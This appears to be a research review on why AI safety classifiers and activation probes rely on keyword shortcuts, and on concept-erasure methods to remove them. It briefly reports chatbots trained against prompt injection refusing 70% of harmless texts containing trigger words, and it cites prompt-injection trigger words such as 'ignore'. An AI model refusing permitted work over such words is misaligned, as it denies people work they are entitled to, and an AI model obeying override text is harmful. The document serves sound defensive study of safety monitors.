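# Erasing keyword shortcuts from safety classifiers while preserving their grasp of harm

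## Keyword shortcuts, guard models and concept erasure

A guard model, or guardrail, is a classifier that labels users' prompts to a language model, or the model's responses, as harmful or safe. If a programmer asks how to "kill a Python process" that has frozen, the guard model should label the question as safe. It should label a request for ways to "kill a person" as harmful. Both prompts contain the word "kill", so a guard model that relies on that word alone will misclassify one of them.

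The pair comes from Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*, a set of 250 safe prompts that share vocabulary with unsafe ones, plus 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. The safe prompts include figures of speech (killing time), harmless targets (killing weeds) and fictional settings (building a weapon in Minecraft). Röttger and colleagues tested chatbots that are now old, not guard models. Meta's Llama 2, with its original standing instructions, refused 38% of the safe prompts outright and another 21.6% in part. It also refused every unsafe prompt at least in part, so it would have scored excellently on a test with only harmful prompts. Röttger and colleagues attribute the refusals of safe prompts to "lexical overfitting", meaning that words like "killing" probably appeared mostly in unsafe contexts during safety training. They could not check this because Meta had not published the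 training data.

In guard models the same failure is a case of shortcut learning. Training adjusts a network until its outputs match the labels on a set of examples, but it doesn't dictate which property of the examples the network relies on. If a word predicts the label well enough, relying on it reduces the error about as much as understanding the request does. In *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025) examined the training data behind *WildGuard* (2024), an open guard model that detects harmful prompts, harmful responses and refusals. The safe examples tend to be questions and the harmful ones commands, so "What", "How" and the question mark all correlate with the safe label. A keyword shortcut is a guard model's use of a word that correlated with the harm label in training but does not determine whether the text is harmful. Tasawong and colleagues found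 guard models relying on such words for both safe and harmful verdicts.

### Guard models that read text and probes that read activations

A language model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. It passes these vectors through a stack of layers, and each layer recalculates them using the surrounding tokens. These internal vectors are also called activations or hidden states. Llama 3.1 8B has eight billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and 32 layers, and keeps 4,096 numbers per token. A text's representation at a given layer, written x, is the vector the network computes for the text at that layer. Researchers often average over a text's tokens to get a single vector for the whole text.

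A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of a text from a model's internal representation of it. As Belinkov (2021) describes in *Probing Classifiers*, researchers run an existing model over many texts, collect its vectors at some layer, and train the probe on those vectors. A linear probe multiplies each number in the vector by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold, so the boundary between its classes is flat. A nonlinear probe, usually a small neural network, can have a curved boundary.

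A guardrail can be either a separate language model or a probe trained on the activations of the model it guards. Llama Guard and WildGuard are language models that developers fine-tuned (trained further) to read a text and output a safety label. The more recent *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of such models that adds a "controversial" label between safe and unsafe, with one version that checks a response token by token as it appears. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests to carry out cyberattacks, and Google has deployed such probes in Gemini. The chatbot computes its activations anyway, so the probe is the only extra computation.

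*Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports a harm probe with 12.6 million parameters, 0.16% as many as the Llama model it reads, while the guard model Aegis-Guard has seven billion. On the BeaverTails dataset, the probe reached an F1 score of 82.7%, against 74.7% for Aegis-Guard. (F1 combines the share of harmful texts that a classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.) But a probe depends on the model underneath it. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) found that fine-tuning the underlying model shifts a probe's error rates at a fixed threshold, and that safety-oriented fine-tuning shifts them more than general fine-tuning does.

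A keyword shortcut is easier to remove from a probe than from a fine-tuned guard model. An engineer can edit the vector the probe receives without changing the chatbot. In a guard model, an edit at one layer affects all the later layers, which are nonlinear and may recover the keyword from whatever traces remain.

### When a word is a shortcut and when it is evidence

*Competency Problems* (2021) comes close to treating every correlation between a word and a label as a shortcut. It assumes that in a language-understanding task, no single feature should carry information about the label on its own, not even "amazing" in film reviews. The assumption has some merit, since context can reverse the meaning of almost any word.

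Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, considers the sentence "the pizza was amazing". If the reviewers in a dataset like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" will correlate with praise. Yet changing "pizza" to "movie" leaves the sentiment alone, while changing "amazing" to "greasy" reverses it. Other reviewers could plausibly dislike pizza, but they are unlikely to use "amazing" as an insult. Word counts cannot distinguish the two cases. They can also miss words that matter. In a dataset with perfectly balanced negation, no sentiment word correlates with the label, even though swapping the word would change the label. Eisenstein concludes that someone has to supply knowledge of the task.

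Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, put the distinction into two quantities:

- The probability of necessity: given a text that contains the word and has a certain label, how likely is the label to change if another fitting word replaces it?
- The probability of sufficiency: given a text that lacks the word and has a different label, how likely is adding the word to produce the label in question?

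In a film review, the title "Titanic" scores low on both necessity and sufficiency, so a sentiment classifier should ignore it. The word "not" scores high on necessity, because nobody can judge a negated sentence without it, but low on sufficiency, because it does not determine the sentiment by itself.

The prompts that guard models classify contain both irrelevant and necessary features. A question mark is irrelevant, like "Titanic", because rephrasing a harmful question as a command leaves it harmful. "Kill" is necessary, like "not". Replacing it with "thank" in the request about a person removes the harm, but using "kill" in a question about a Python process is harmless. The name of a weapon is also a necessary feature, since it raises the probability that a prompt is harmful and is part of what the sentence means. Asking how to build a bomb differs from asking how to build a shelf by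 one word, and a guard model that could not detect that word could not distinguish the two requests. The sensible aim is therefore to stop the model from classifying a prompt by such a word alone, while still letting it use the word together with its context. Joshi and colleagues observed directly that removing a necessary feature from a network's representations hurt its performance, while removing an irrelevant one hardly did.

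Some false alarms do not come from keywords. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, compares analysing a malicious program during an authorised investigation with adapting the same program for an unauthorised attack. The two requests can use identical technical vocabulary but require opposite verdicts. Schwarz treats harm as a joint product of the text, the intent behind it and the circumstances of use, and his labelling rules state that "dangerous vocabulary alone is insufficient". A guard model may be responding to a whole topic rather than any single word. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) similarly finds that the scores of probes for regulatory compliance track a broad register of risk, not how a rule applies to the case. Erasing a list of words would not remove this dependence on topic or register. And if the verdict depends on whether the user really has authorisation,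 the text may not contain the answer, in which case no edit to the representation can supply it.

### Presence, use and damage

Let k record whether a text contains the targeted words, and y whether it is harmful. Every text then falls into one of four groups.

| | Harmful (y = 1) | Safe (y = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| "Kill" present (k = 1) | How do I kill a person? | How do I kill a Python process? |
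| "Kill" absent (k = 0) | How do I poison my neighbour? | How do I restart a Python process? |

Three questions about a guard model are easy to confuse: whether its representation contains keyword information, whether the classifier uses that information, and whether the harm information is intact.

A probe trained to predict k can show that a representation contains information about k, but a failed probe does not show that the information is absent. A successful probe's accuracy must also be compared with a baseline, because a flexible probe can memorise its training data. Belinkov describes a control in which researchers scramble the labels and train the probe again. Nonlinear probes often do well on scrambled labels too, so their raw accuracy can reflect the probe's ability to memorise more than the content of the representation.

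A guard model may carry a clear trace of the word "kill" through all its layers without using it to reach a verdict. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) proposed a more direct test of use, which is to remove the information and see whether the model's behaviour changes. The removal may also destroy other information, so the test needs controls. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) applied it with controls to BERT, an older language model, removing information about grammatical relations between words. BERT's accuracy at predicting words started at 94.1%. An older removal method, iterative nullspace projection, cut it to 8.7%, but deleting the same number of random directions cut it to 4.7%, so the drop did not show that BERT uses grammar. With LEACE, a more precise method, accuracy fell to 86.8%, compared with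 93.7% after the matching random deletion, which is decent evidence that BERT uses the grammatical information.

A guard model's verdicts can correlate with a keyword even if the model doesn't use that keyword as a shortcut. Prompts that contain "kill" are more often harmful, so even a perfect guard model would flag them more often. A test for a shortcut should therefore hold harm fixed, for example by checking whether the model flags safe prompts that contain "kill" more often than safe prompts that don't.

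Damage to the harm information needs a separate check, and average accuracy can hide it. Suppose nine in ten prompts with "kill" are harmful. A guard model that flags all of them is right 90% of the time but wrong on every safe prompt. Worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four groups in the table, makes this failure visible. A guard model can also do well on the datasets it trained on and fail on others. Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation checks for this by training on all the available datasets but one and testing on the one left out.

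### What concept erasure promises

Concept erasure transforms a representation x into a new one, r(x), from which a chosen concept, which here would be k, can no longer be predicted. Whether a concept can be predicted depends on the classifier, so *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) defines guardedness with respect to a specified family of classifiers.

Linear guardedness means that no linear classifier can predict the concept from r(x) better than a guess that is the same for every text. *LEACE* (2023) proves that this holds exactly when the average representation is the same for every value of the concept. If the concept is whether a text contains "kill", texts with and without the word must have the same average vector. LEACE makes these averages equal while changing the vectors as little as possible. The guarantee holds on the data used to fit the transformation but can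 weaken on new texts.

Groups with equal averages can still differ in shape. For example, the texts without the keyword might form a tight cluster of points, and the texts with it a ring around that cluster. Both groups have the same centre and no straight line separates them, but a nonlinear probe can detect the keyword from the distance to the centre. Nonlinear guardedness rules this out by requiring r(x) to be statistically independent of the concept, so that no classifier of any kind can do better than a constant guess. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) proves that a suitable network could achieve this and keep all the other information, provided that information is independent of the concept to begin with. Violent words and harmful intent are plainly entangled, and in that case, the paper notes, perfect erasure and perfect preservation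 are incompatible.

Some researchers instead remove components of the network's activity. They train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to break each representation into many units, most of which are inactive for any given text. A single unit, or feature, often corresponds to an idea people can recognize, and researchers can switch off the features that respond to a keyword. This gives finer control, but it does not by itself guarantee that the concept can no longer be predicted from the representation.

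The entanglement also requires a choice about which texts to compare. Marginal erasure makes the keyword unpredictable across all texts, while conditional erasure makes it unpredictable among texts with the same harm label. Suppose half of 1,000 prompts are harmful, and "kill" appears in 400 of the harmful prompts and 100 of the safe ones. If a representation contains only the correct verdict, a probe that predicts "keyword present" for harmful prompts and "absent" for safe ones will be right 800 times, against 500 for a constant guess. Marginal erasure would therefore have to alter even this ideal representation, whereas conditional erasure could leave it unchanged, because the verdict gives no further information about the word among prompts with the same label.

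He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, study the same conflict in chest X-rays, where the task is to detect a collapsed lung and the concept to erase is a chest tube, a common treatment for it. They prove that when the task and concept are associated, no representation can satisfy both marginal and conditional linear guardedness and still carry a linear signal for the task. After marginal erasure, the representations of images with and without a tube had the same average overall, but the tube remained detectable among patients with the same diagnosis.

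Conditional erasure fits the aim for guard models much better, since it targets the information a keyword carries beyond the harm label and preserves the label. However, it can also remove useful distinctions between harmful requests. A representation detailed enough to distinguish a request to kill someone from a request to poison someone will usually reveal which one contained "kill", even though both are harmful. Removing that difference may be harmless if the network has already classified the request by that layer, but at an earlier layer it could remove part of what the network needs to interpret the request.

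## How far guard models and probes depend on keywords

### Words that predict the label

To find candidate shortcuts, Tasawong and colleagues scored the words in a guard model's training data by how strongly each one goes with a label. Their measure, local mutual information, is:

LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) × log( p(y | w) / p(y) )

Here w is a word and y is a label, safe or harmful. The first factor, p(w, y), is the probability that they occur together. The logarithm is positive if the label is more likely given the word than overall. A word therefore scores high only if it is common and informative.

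The scoring strongly favors common words. Suppose half the prompts in a dataset are harmful, "how" appears in 30% of the safe prompts and 10% of the harmful ones, and "bomb" appears in 1% of the harmful prompts and no safe ones. Every prompt containing "bomb" is harmful, but "how" still scores about 17 times higher. Many of the top-ranked words are therefore function words. In WildGuard's training data, the five strongest signs of a safe prompt are "What", "How", "I", "can" and the question mark. The signs of a harmful prompt include "write", "create" and "generate", but also "of", "and" and "the". Erasing violent vocabulary from a representation would not remove any of these signals.

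To check whether guard models use these words, Tasawong and colleagues took the 100 words most associated with harm, drew between 1 and 100 of them at random and strung them together without grammar, as in "controversial target from against:". A guard model should label such a string safe because it contains no request. WildGuard and Nvidia's NemoGuard generally flagged more strings as the number of harm-associated words grew, in contrast to strings of random words. The words can therefore make a model more likely to label text harmful even when it contains no request. But a model can judge gibberish only by its words, so the test cannot show how much they affect its judgment of a meaningful sentence.

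Words associated with the safe label also caused guard models to miss harmful prompts. At worst, WildGuard missed 2.9% of 683 harmful prompts and NemoGuard missed 19.8%, though NemoGuard missed some of those prompts even without those words.

Tasawong and colleagues then ran six guard models on six benchmarks. WildGuard had the highest average F1, 79.6%. On average, it caught 93.6% of harmful prompts (recall), but only 69.2% of the prompts it flagged were harmful (precision). The table compares its precision on each benchmark with the mix of words in that benchmark's safe prompts. In WildGuard's training data, safe-associated words make up 33.0% of the words in safe prompts, and harm-associated words make up 16.5%.

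| Benchmark | Safe-associated words in safe prompts | Harm-associated words in safe prompts | WildGuard's precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 29.4% | 13.2% | 98.4% |
| WildGuardTest | 17.5% | 27.6% | 92.6% |
| ORBench | 14.6% | 29.8% | 39.9% |
| ToxicChat | 10.7% | 23.8% | 57.4% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 7.3% | 26.3% | 58.2% |
| JailbreakBench | 3.7% | 31.2% | 68.8% |

WildGuard does best on XSTest, where the mix is closest to its training data, and Tasawong and colleagues read this as a sign of keyword reliance. But its performance only loosely tracks similarity to the training data. JailbreakBench is the furthest from that data, yet WildGuard is much more precise there than on ORBench. Precision also depends on the share of harmful prompts, which varies between benchmarks.

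The harmful prompts in XSTest are a better check. They contain 36.2% safe-associated words and 13.5% harm-associated words, so their vocabulary resembles that of WildGuard's safe training examples. A classifier that only counted these words would miss most of them, but WildGuard caught 91.5%. It evidently gives keywords some weight but also uses much other information.

### Subtracting the score of a shuffled copy

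Tasawong and colleagues also tried to reduce the reliance without retraining the model. They shuffle the words of a prompt, which destroys most of its meaning but keeps its keywords, and run the guard model on the shuffled copy. The copy's score serves as an estimate of what the keywords contribute, and they subtract it from the original score:

corrected score = f(X) − α × λ × f(shuffled X)

Here f(X) is the guard model's raw score for prompt X, before conversion into a probability. The weight λ depends on the proportion of label-associated words in the prompt, and α, which is at most 1, sets the strength of the correction. The correction can target either harm-associated or safe-associated words.

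Full-strength correction for harm-associated words raised WildGuard's average precision from 69.2% to 75.0% and lowered its recall from 93.6% to 86.3%. On a test set with exactly these rates and 1,000 harmful prompts, false alarms would fall from about 417 to 288, and the model would miss 73 more harmful prompts. F1 rose slightly, from 79.6% to 80.2%, and peaked at 80.8% at intermediate strengths. Correcting for safe-associated words raised recall to 95.0% but lowered precision to 65.1% and F1 to 77.2%.

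Subtracting the shuffled copy's score can remove false alarms, but it can also make the model miss harmful requests. Suppose the model flags any prompt with a score above zero, and the correction subtracts the full score of the shuffled copy. A question about killing a Python process scores 1 and its shuffled copy scores 2, so the corrected score is −1 and the model no longer flags it. But a harmful request in mild language might have the same two scores, and the model would then miss it. The correction uses only the model's existing scores and a count of keywords, so if these are the same for a safe prompt and a harmful one, no choice of α can separate them.

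Shuffling is also a crude way to isolate a shortcut. A jumbled request to build a bomb still contains "bomb", so subtracting the shuffled copy's score removes legitimate evidence along with the shortcut. The slight rise in F1 suggests that the correction helped slightly more than it hurt at some strengths, but raising the alarm threshold also trades recall for precision, so a fair test would compare the correction with a higher threshold at equal recall. Tasawong and colleagues conclude that the method does not promote understanding of a prompt's meaning, and they recommend dealing with shortcuts during training.

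### Probes that learn the form of a dataset

Probes can fail much more severely. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect malicious prompts from the activations of Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each probe was a support vector machine, a classifier that places the boundary between two classes as far as possible from the nearest examples of each. Its input was the last layer's vector for the prompt's last token. Each training set combined one collection of harmful prompts with one of ordinary prompts, such as Alpaca, a set of instructions for chatbots.

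Wang and colleagues report "accuracy" throughout, but it measures different things on different test sets, because most contain only harmful or only harmless texts.

| Test set | Contents | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out part of the training datasets | Harmful and harmless | Share of all prompts the probe labels correctly | Over 98% |
| HarmBench and AdvBench, as new datasets | Harmful only | Share the probe catches | 0.0–43.4% |
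| Dolly, as a new dataset | Harmless only | Share the probe passes as harmless | 79.2–95.2% |
| Harmless rewrites of harmful prompts | Harmless only | Share the probe passes as harmless | 8.0–37.0% |
| Paraphrases of those rewrites | Harmless only | Share the probe passes as harmless | 82.7–100% |
| Safe half of XSTest | Harmless only | Share the probe wrongly flags | 40–80% |

The probes fail on new datasets almost entirely because they classify most harmful prompts as harmless. A probe on Llama 3.1 70B, trained on Alpaca and ForbiddenQuestions, caught 0.4% of the prompts in AdvBench. Larger models did not help. When BeaverTailsEval was the harmful training set instead, the probe on the 70B model caught 16.7% of AdvBench, while the probe on the 8B model caught 41.7%.

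The form of the prompts is one plausible cause. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while AdvBench and much of Alpaca consist of commands, so a probe could have learned to associate commands with the harmless label. Alternatively, the scores of all the new prompts may have shifted together. A probe might then still rank harmful prompts above harmless ones, but its threshold would be in the wrong place. Accuracy at a single threshold can't show whether the probe ranks prompts badly or only has a misplaced threshold.

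As a baseline, Wang and colleagues trained naive Bayes classifiers, which classify a prompt by how often its words and short word sequences (n-grams) occur in harmful and harmless prompts. Without access to a language model's activations, these classifiers still scored 84% to 100%, and mostly above 95%, on held-out parts of the training datasets. Counting words is therefore almost enough to solve the task. This doesn't prove that the probes relied on the same words, but it makes a score of 98% on this kind of data very weak evidence that a probe detects harm.

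The harmless rewrites give more direct evidence. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to replace the harmful content of each prompt while keeping its length and grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of the rewrites as harmful, although a probe that relied only on dangerous words should have passed them. When GPT-4o then paraphrased the rewrites to change their structure, the probes on Llama 3.1 passed 96% to 98% of them, up from about 21%. This suggests that the probes relied mainly on sentence structure.

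GPT-4o was instructed to use substitutes that sounded like the originals, such as "book" for "bomb" and "lauder clothes" for "launder money". Some rewrites must have read very strangely, and paraphrasing would have tidied up the odd wording as well as changing the structure, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effects of these two changes.

The false alarms on XSTest show that vocabulary matters too. Erasing "kill" from the representation might reduce those errors, but it would not fix a probe that flags a request for bread because it has the same structure as a request for a bomb.

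### Missing information or undemanding training data

Wang and colleagues conclude that probes learn superficial patterns. This could be because the representations lack information about harm, or because they contain it but the probes could fit the training data without using it. Erasure could help a guardrail only in the second case, because in the first the classifier would have nothing better to use once the shortcut was removed.

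Some results look like evidence that the information is missing. Probes on the first, middle and last layers all did badly on AdvBench, and neither logistic regression nor a small neural network fixed this. The neural network did better than the support vector machine on the paraphrases (90.2% against 82.7%), but it still passed only about 23% to 30% of the harmless rewrites. In a two-dimensional plot of the activations, the harmful prompts and their harmless rewrites overlapped.

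This evidence is not decisive. The plot used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the vectors vary most. Sentence structure can easily dominate those directions while harm information lies along another. The probes at different layers and the different types of classifier all learned from the same kind of data. Every harmful training prompt came from one collection and every harmless prompt from another, so a classifier could reduce its training error by using any difference between the collections. The data included no harmless prompts structured like harmful ones, which would have penalised the shortcut.

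Other results suggest that the models can recognise harm even when probes trained on them miss it. When Wang and colleagues asked the smaller Gemma and Llama models and the 14B Qwen model directly whether a prompt was safe, the models answered correctly on 96.5% to 100% of prompts from Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench. Probes on the same models caught at most 43.4% of the harmful prompts from new datasets.

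Even so, this does not prove that the probes had the information they needed. Asking for a verdict changes the input, and therefore the activations, and a model might work out whether a prompt is harmful only when asked. Vocabulary could also explain some of the success, since Wang and colleagues did not ask the models the same question about the harmless rewrites or the safe XSTest prompts.

The experiments therefore show that probes could fit the training data without detecting harm, but they don't show how much information about harm the representations held. A better test would train a probe on paired prompts that share their structure and vocabulary but differ in harm, then test it on a new dataset. Success would show that the information is present, and failure would be reasonable evidence that it is missing or that this kind of probe cannot extract it. The training data also limits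 what erasure can achieve. If an engineer erases sentence structure and retrains the probe on the same two collections, the probe can still separate them by length, topic or punctuation.

### False alarms on harm-related words

Guard models wrongly flagged far fewer of XSTest's safe prompts than the probes, which flagged 40% to 80% of them. One such prompt is "How can I not bomb the test at school?" The guard model in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) compares a harmless and a harmful interpretation of each prompt before it decides. It flagged 4.0% of the safe prompts, and an earlier version that writes out its reasoning flagged 4.8%. The precision and recall that Islam and colleagues list for Meta's guards imply rates of about 3% for Llama Guard 3 and 7% for Llama Guard 4. The figures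 from Tasawong and colleagues imply about 1% for WildGuard, 15% for NemoGuard and 20% for Google's ShieldGemma 9B.

A guard model can avoid false alarms by flagging very little, so its false-alarm rate means little without its detection rate. Llama Guard 3 and 4 caught only 80.0% and 77.5% of the harmful XSTest prompts, while the new model from Islam and colleagues caught 95.5%.

In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) report false alarms and F1 scores for 13 guard models. They measured false alarms on PHTest, a set of harmless prompts with suspicious wording, such as "how to kill a mosquito". The table shows ten of the models, with their average F1 on six benchmarks that mix harmful and harmless texts.

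| Guard model | Harmless PHTest prompts flagged | Average F1 on harm benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 27B | 2.0% | 35.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 5.2% | 78.1% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 6.8% | 75.8% |
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 12.1% | 84.9% |
| NemoGuard 8B | 19.7% | 83.2% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 19.8% | 82.8% |
| WildGuard 7B | 23.0% | 84.8% |
| Granite Guardian 5B | 26.7% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 31.9% | 80.0% |
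| Granite Guardian 2B | 72.1% | 70.1% |

Several of the best detectors still wrongly flag about a fifth of these prompts. WildGuard flags hardly any safe prompts in XSTest but 23.0% in PHTest, so a good result on XSTest doesn't guarantee one on similar prompts from elsewhere. The Qwen3Guard figures come from its strict mode, which flags more texts because it counts its "controversial" category as unsafe.

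Lek and colleagues argue that training a guard model to output a single verdict encourages shortcuts. Their own model, LLaDA-Guard, instead hides some of a prompt's words and estimates how well it can restore them, first assuming the prompt is safe and then assuming it is unsafe. It chooses the label that makes the original words more likely, so every word contributes to the decision. This may explain why it has a high F1 and raises fewer false alarms than WildGuard. But Llama Guard 3 and 4 output ordinary verdicts and raise even fewer, so training on verdicts cannot be the whole cause of the problem.

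In *GLiGuard*, Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) analyse such mistakes in their own, much smaller guard model. The model classified a question about whether to "charge people for a newsletter" as non-violent crime, and it flagged harmless uses of "punish" and "burn it down". Some apparent false alarms were due to doubtful labels. For example, the model flagged "I need a hit man. Can you find me one?", which one benchmark labels as safe. Zaratiana and colleagues think the benchmark scores overstate the model's false-alarm rate. Anyone measuring the effect of erasure on a few dozen errors would need to check the labels by hand.

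### False alarms on prompt-injection words

Other guards look for prompt injection, which is text containing instructions meant to override those of the system's developer. Attacks often include words such as "ignore", and *InjecGuard* (2024) found that guards had learned to treat the word itself as a sign of attack. It introduced NotInject, a set of harmless prompts that each contain one to three such words, so any prompt a guard flags is a false alarm.

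General harm guards do fairly well on these harmless prompts with trigger words. Lek and colleagues found that Qwen3Guard flagged none of the prompts with one trigger word and 3.5% of those with three. Granite Guardian's rate rose from 1.8% to 10.6%, while ShieldGemma and LLaDA-Guard flagged nothing. Each level has only 113 prompts, so 3.5% is four prompts. These models also learned mainly from harmful requests, which may have taught them little about the word "ignore".

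Guards built to detect prompt injection do much worse. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested five of them on the NotInject prompts that contain three trigger words, then retested them with those words removed. They also measured false alarms on ordinary safe prompts.

| Guard model | Ordinary safe prompts flagged | NotInject prompts flagged | NotInject prompts flagged after removal of trigger words |
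|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| Lakera Guard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

The last column separates reliance on trigger words from a general tendency to raise false alarms. Removing the words eliminated more than half of ProtectAI v2's false alarms but barely changed Deepset's, because Deepset flags most harmless text anyway. Lakera Guard's false-alarm rate is 49 percentage points higher on NotInject than on ordinary prompts, but removing the trigger words lowers it by only 11 points. Something else about the NotInject prompts, perhaps their topics or phrasing, must account for most of the rest, so even perfect erasure of the trigger words would probably leave Lakera Guard with a serious false-alarm problem.

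Technical writing about attacks is harder still for detectors to classify. *The Mirror Design Pattern* (2026) tested detectors on 2,386 harmless documents about security, many of which quote attacks in order to discuss them. A classifier based purely on vocabulary flagged 51.9% of the documents, and the 22-million-parameter version of Prompt Guard 2 flagged 21.3%. A quoted attack uses the same words as a real one, so a detector has to distinguish giving an instruction from describing it.

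Chatbots trained to resist prompt injection can also come to rely on keywords. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) found that one such training method, StruQ, led a model to refuse 70% to 71% of harmless texts with trigger words, including documentation on how to "ignore whitespace differences". In the tests by Li and colleagues, models trained with StruQ refused only 12% to 15% of the NotInject prompts. This gap is another reason not to treat the refusal rate on a single test set as a fixed property of a method.

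Some recent classifiers seem to have largely solved the problem, at least on easier tests. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) reports that the models it tested with at least four billion parameters raised no false alarms on 50 harmless prompts containing security keywords. With only 50 prompts, that result is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 7%. *Exstill* (2026) describes a guard model that flags 9.8% of a set of harmless prompts, less than half the rate of Qwen3Guard 4B, while staying within about one F1 point of it at detecting harm. Good detection therefore doesn't require a high false-alarm rate.

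Training on the right examples can also remove most false alarms in a narrow domain. Chen (2026), in *COGNIT-Guard*, collected Chinese legal questions that contain high-risk terms, such as whether posting radical slogans abroad is a crime under a particular article. A general-purpose classifier flagged 35.7% of the 238 harmless questions in the test set. After training on similar examples, it flagged only one (0.4%), but its accuracy on a broader safety benchmark fell from 60.3% to 56.8%. When Chen added general safety examples to the training, that accuracy rose to between 64% and 65%, and false alarms on the legal questions stayed at or below 0.4%.

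## Linear erasure of gender from biographies

In a common test of linear erasure, a classifier has to predict people's professions from short biographies, and the concept to erase is their gender. For *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected 397,340 English biographies from the web, covering 28 professions. They hid each biography's opening sentence, which names the profession, and inferred the person's gender from the pronouns. The task has the same structure as a guard model's, with the profession in place of the harm label y and gender in place of the keyword label k.

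Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data. A classifier that saw only which words a biography contained recognised 71% of the male surgeons but 54.5% of the female ones, so women made up only 11.6% of the surgeons it identified correctly. The difference between these rates is the true positive rate gap, or gap for short. It measures reliance on gender because it compares people in the same profession. Similarly, comparing a guard model's false alarm rates on safe prompts with and without "kill" measures its reliance on that word.

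When De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the biographies, the gaps shrank and overall accuracy stayed about the same. But new classifiers could still identify a person's gender from the remaining text 65.5% to 68.2% of the time. The sample for this test had equal numbers of men and women in every profession, so the classifiers could not infer gender from profession alone. The remaining clues included words such as "husband" and "women", along with many weaker signals. De-Arteaga and colleagues concluded that deleting every word correlated with gender would not be feasible. Erasing gender from the representation instead of the text might remove these weaker signals too.

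However, gender is easier to erase than a violent word because it has no bearing on whether someone is a surgeon, whereas "kill" is often part of what makes a request harmful. A method that works on biographies could therefore still fail on a guard model.

### Removing one direction at a time

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection, which repeats two steps:

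1. Train a linear classifier to predict gender from the representations. Its weights form a vector w.
2. Remove from every representation its component along w, replacing x with x − w(w·x)/(w·w). The classifier now gives every text the same score and is useless.

A new classifier can usually still find some gender information along another direction, so the procedure continues until no linear classifier does better than a constant guess. The name comes from the nullspace of w, the set of vectors whose dot product with w is zero.

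Ravfogel and colleagues first tried this on GloVe, an older set of word vectors. Initially, a linear classifier could perfectly separate words with male associations from those with female associations. After 35 rounds, its accuracy was 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%. Another nonlinear classifier, a support vector machine with a curved boundary, did no better than chance on the same vectors. Testing only that classifier would have led to the wrong conclusion that the gender information was gone.

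The directions also had to be learned from data. Removing ten learned directions cut linear accuracy to 54.4%, while removing ten chosen by hand, such as the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she", cut it only to 80.7%. A list of violent words would probably be an equally incomplete guide to how a guard model represents them.

Ravfogel and colleagues trained 300 gender classifiers in succession on BERT's representations of the biographies. Accuracy at predicting professions fell from 80.9% to 75.2%, and the gender gap, combined across professions as a root mean square, fell from 0.184 to 0.095. They trained each classifier on people from a single, randomly chosen profession, because gender can be linearly unpredictable over a whole dataset and still predictable among nurses. This refinement is an early form of conditional erasure, and it matters for guard models.

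They also varied how strongly the concept correlated with the task, using tweets labelled by sentiment and by the author's race. When the two were uncorrelated, erasing race lowered sentiment accuracy from 76% to 75%. When 80% of the positive tweets came from one group and 80% of the negative tweets from the other, erasing race lowered accuracy from 84% to 67%. Part of that drop came from losing the shortcut, which had raised the original accuracy from 76% to 84%. But 67% is well below 76%, so the procedure must have removed genuine sentiment information too.

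*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single projection, along the difference between the two groups' average vectors, hid gender about as well as 35 rounds of projection and changed the rest of the representation space less.

### Why equal averages are enough

The single projection works because linear guardedness depends only on the averages, as *LEACE* proved. A linear classifier gives each text a score and incurs a loss that depends on the score and the true label. The usual training losses are convex, so the average loss over texts with the same label is at least as large as the loss at their average score. For a linear classifier, that average score is the score of the average vector. If texts with and without a keyword have the same average vector, giving every text that vector's score does at least as well as scoring each text separately,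 so no linear classifier can beat a constant guess.

Conversely, if the averages differ, a classifier that starts from the best constant guess can reduce its loss by adding a small weight along the difference.

Equal averages are in turn the same thing as zero covariance between the representation and the concept. If k is 1 for texts with the keyword and 0 for the rest, and p is the share of texts with it, then for each number xᵢ in the representation:

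Cov(xᵢ, k) = p(1 − p) × (average xᵢ with the keyword − average xᵢ without it)

Suppose an eraser multiplies x by a matrix P and adds a constant. The covariance of the result with k is P × Cov(x, k), so the eraser achieves linear guardedness exactly when P maps the vector Cov(x, k) to zero. For a concept with two values, this means removing a single direction. The set of vectors that P maps to zero is called its kernel.

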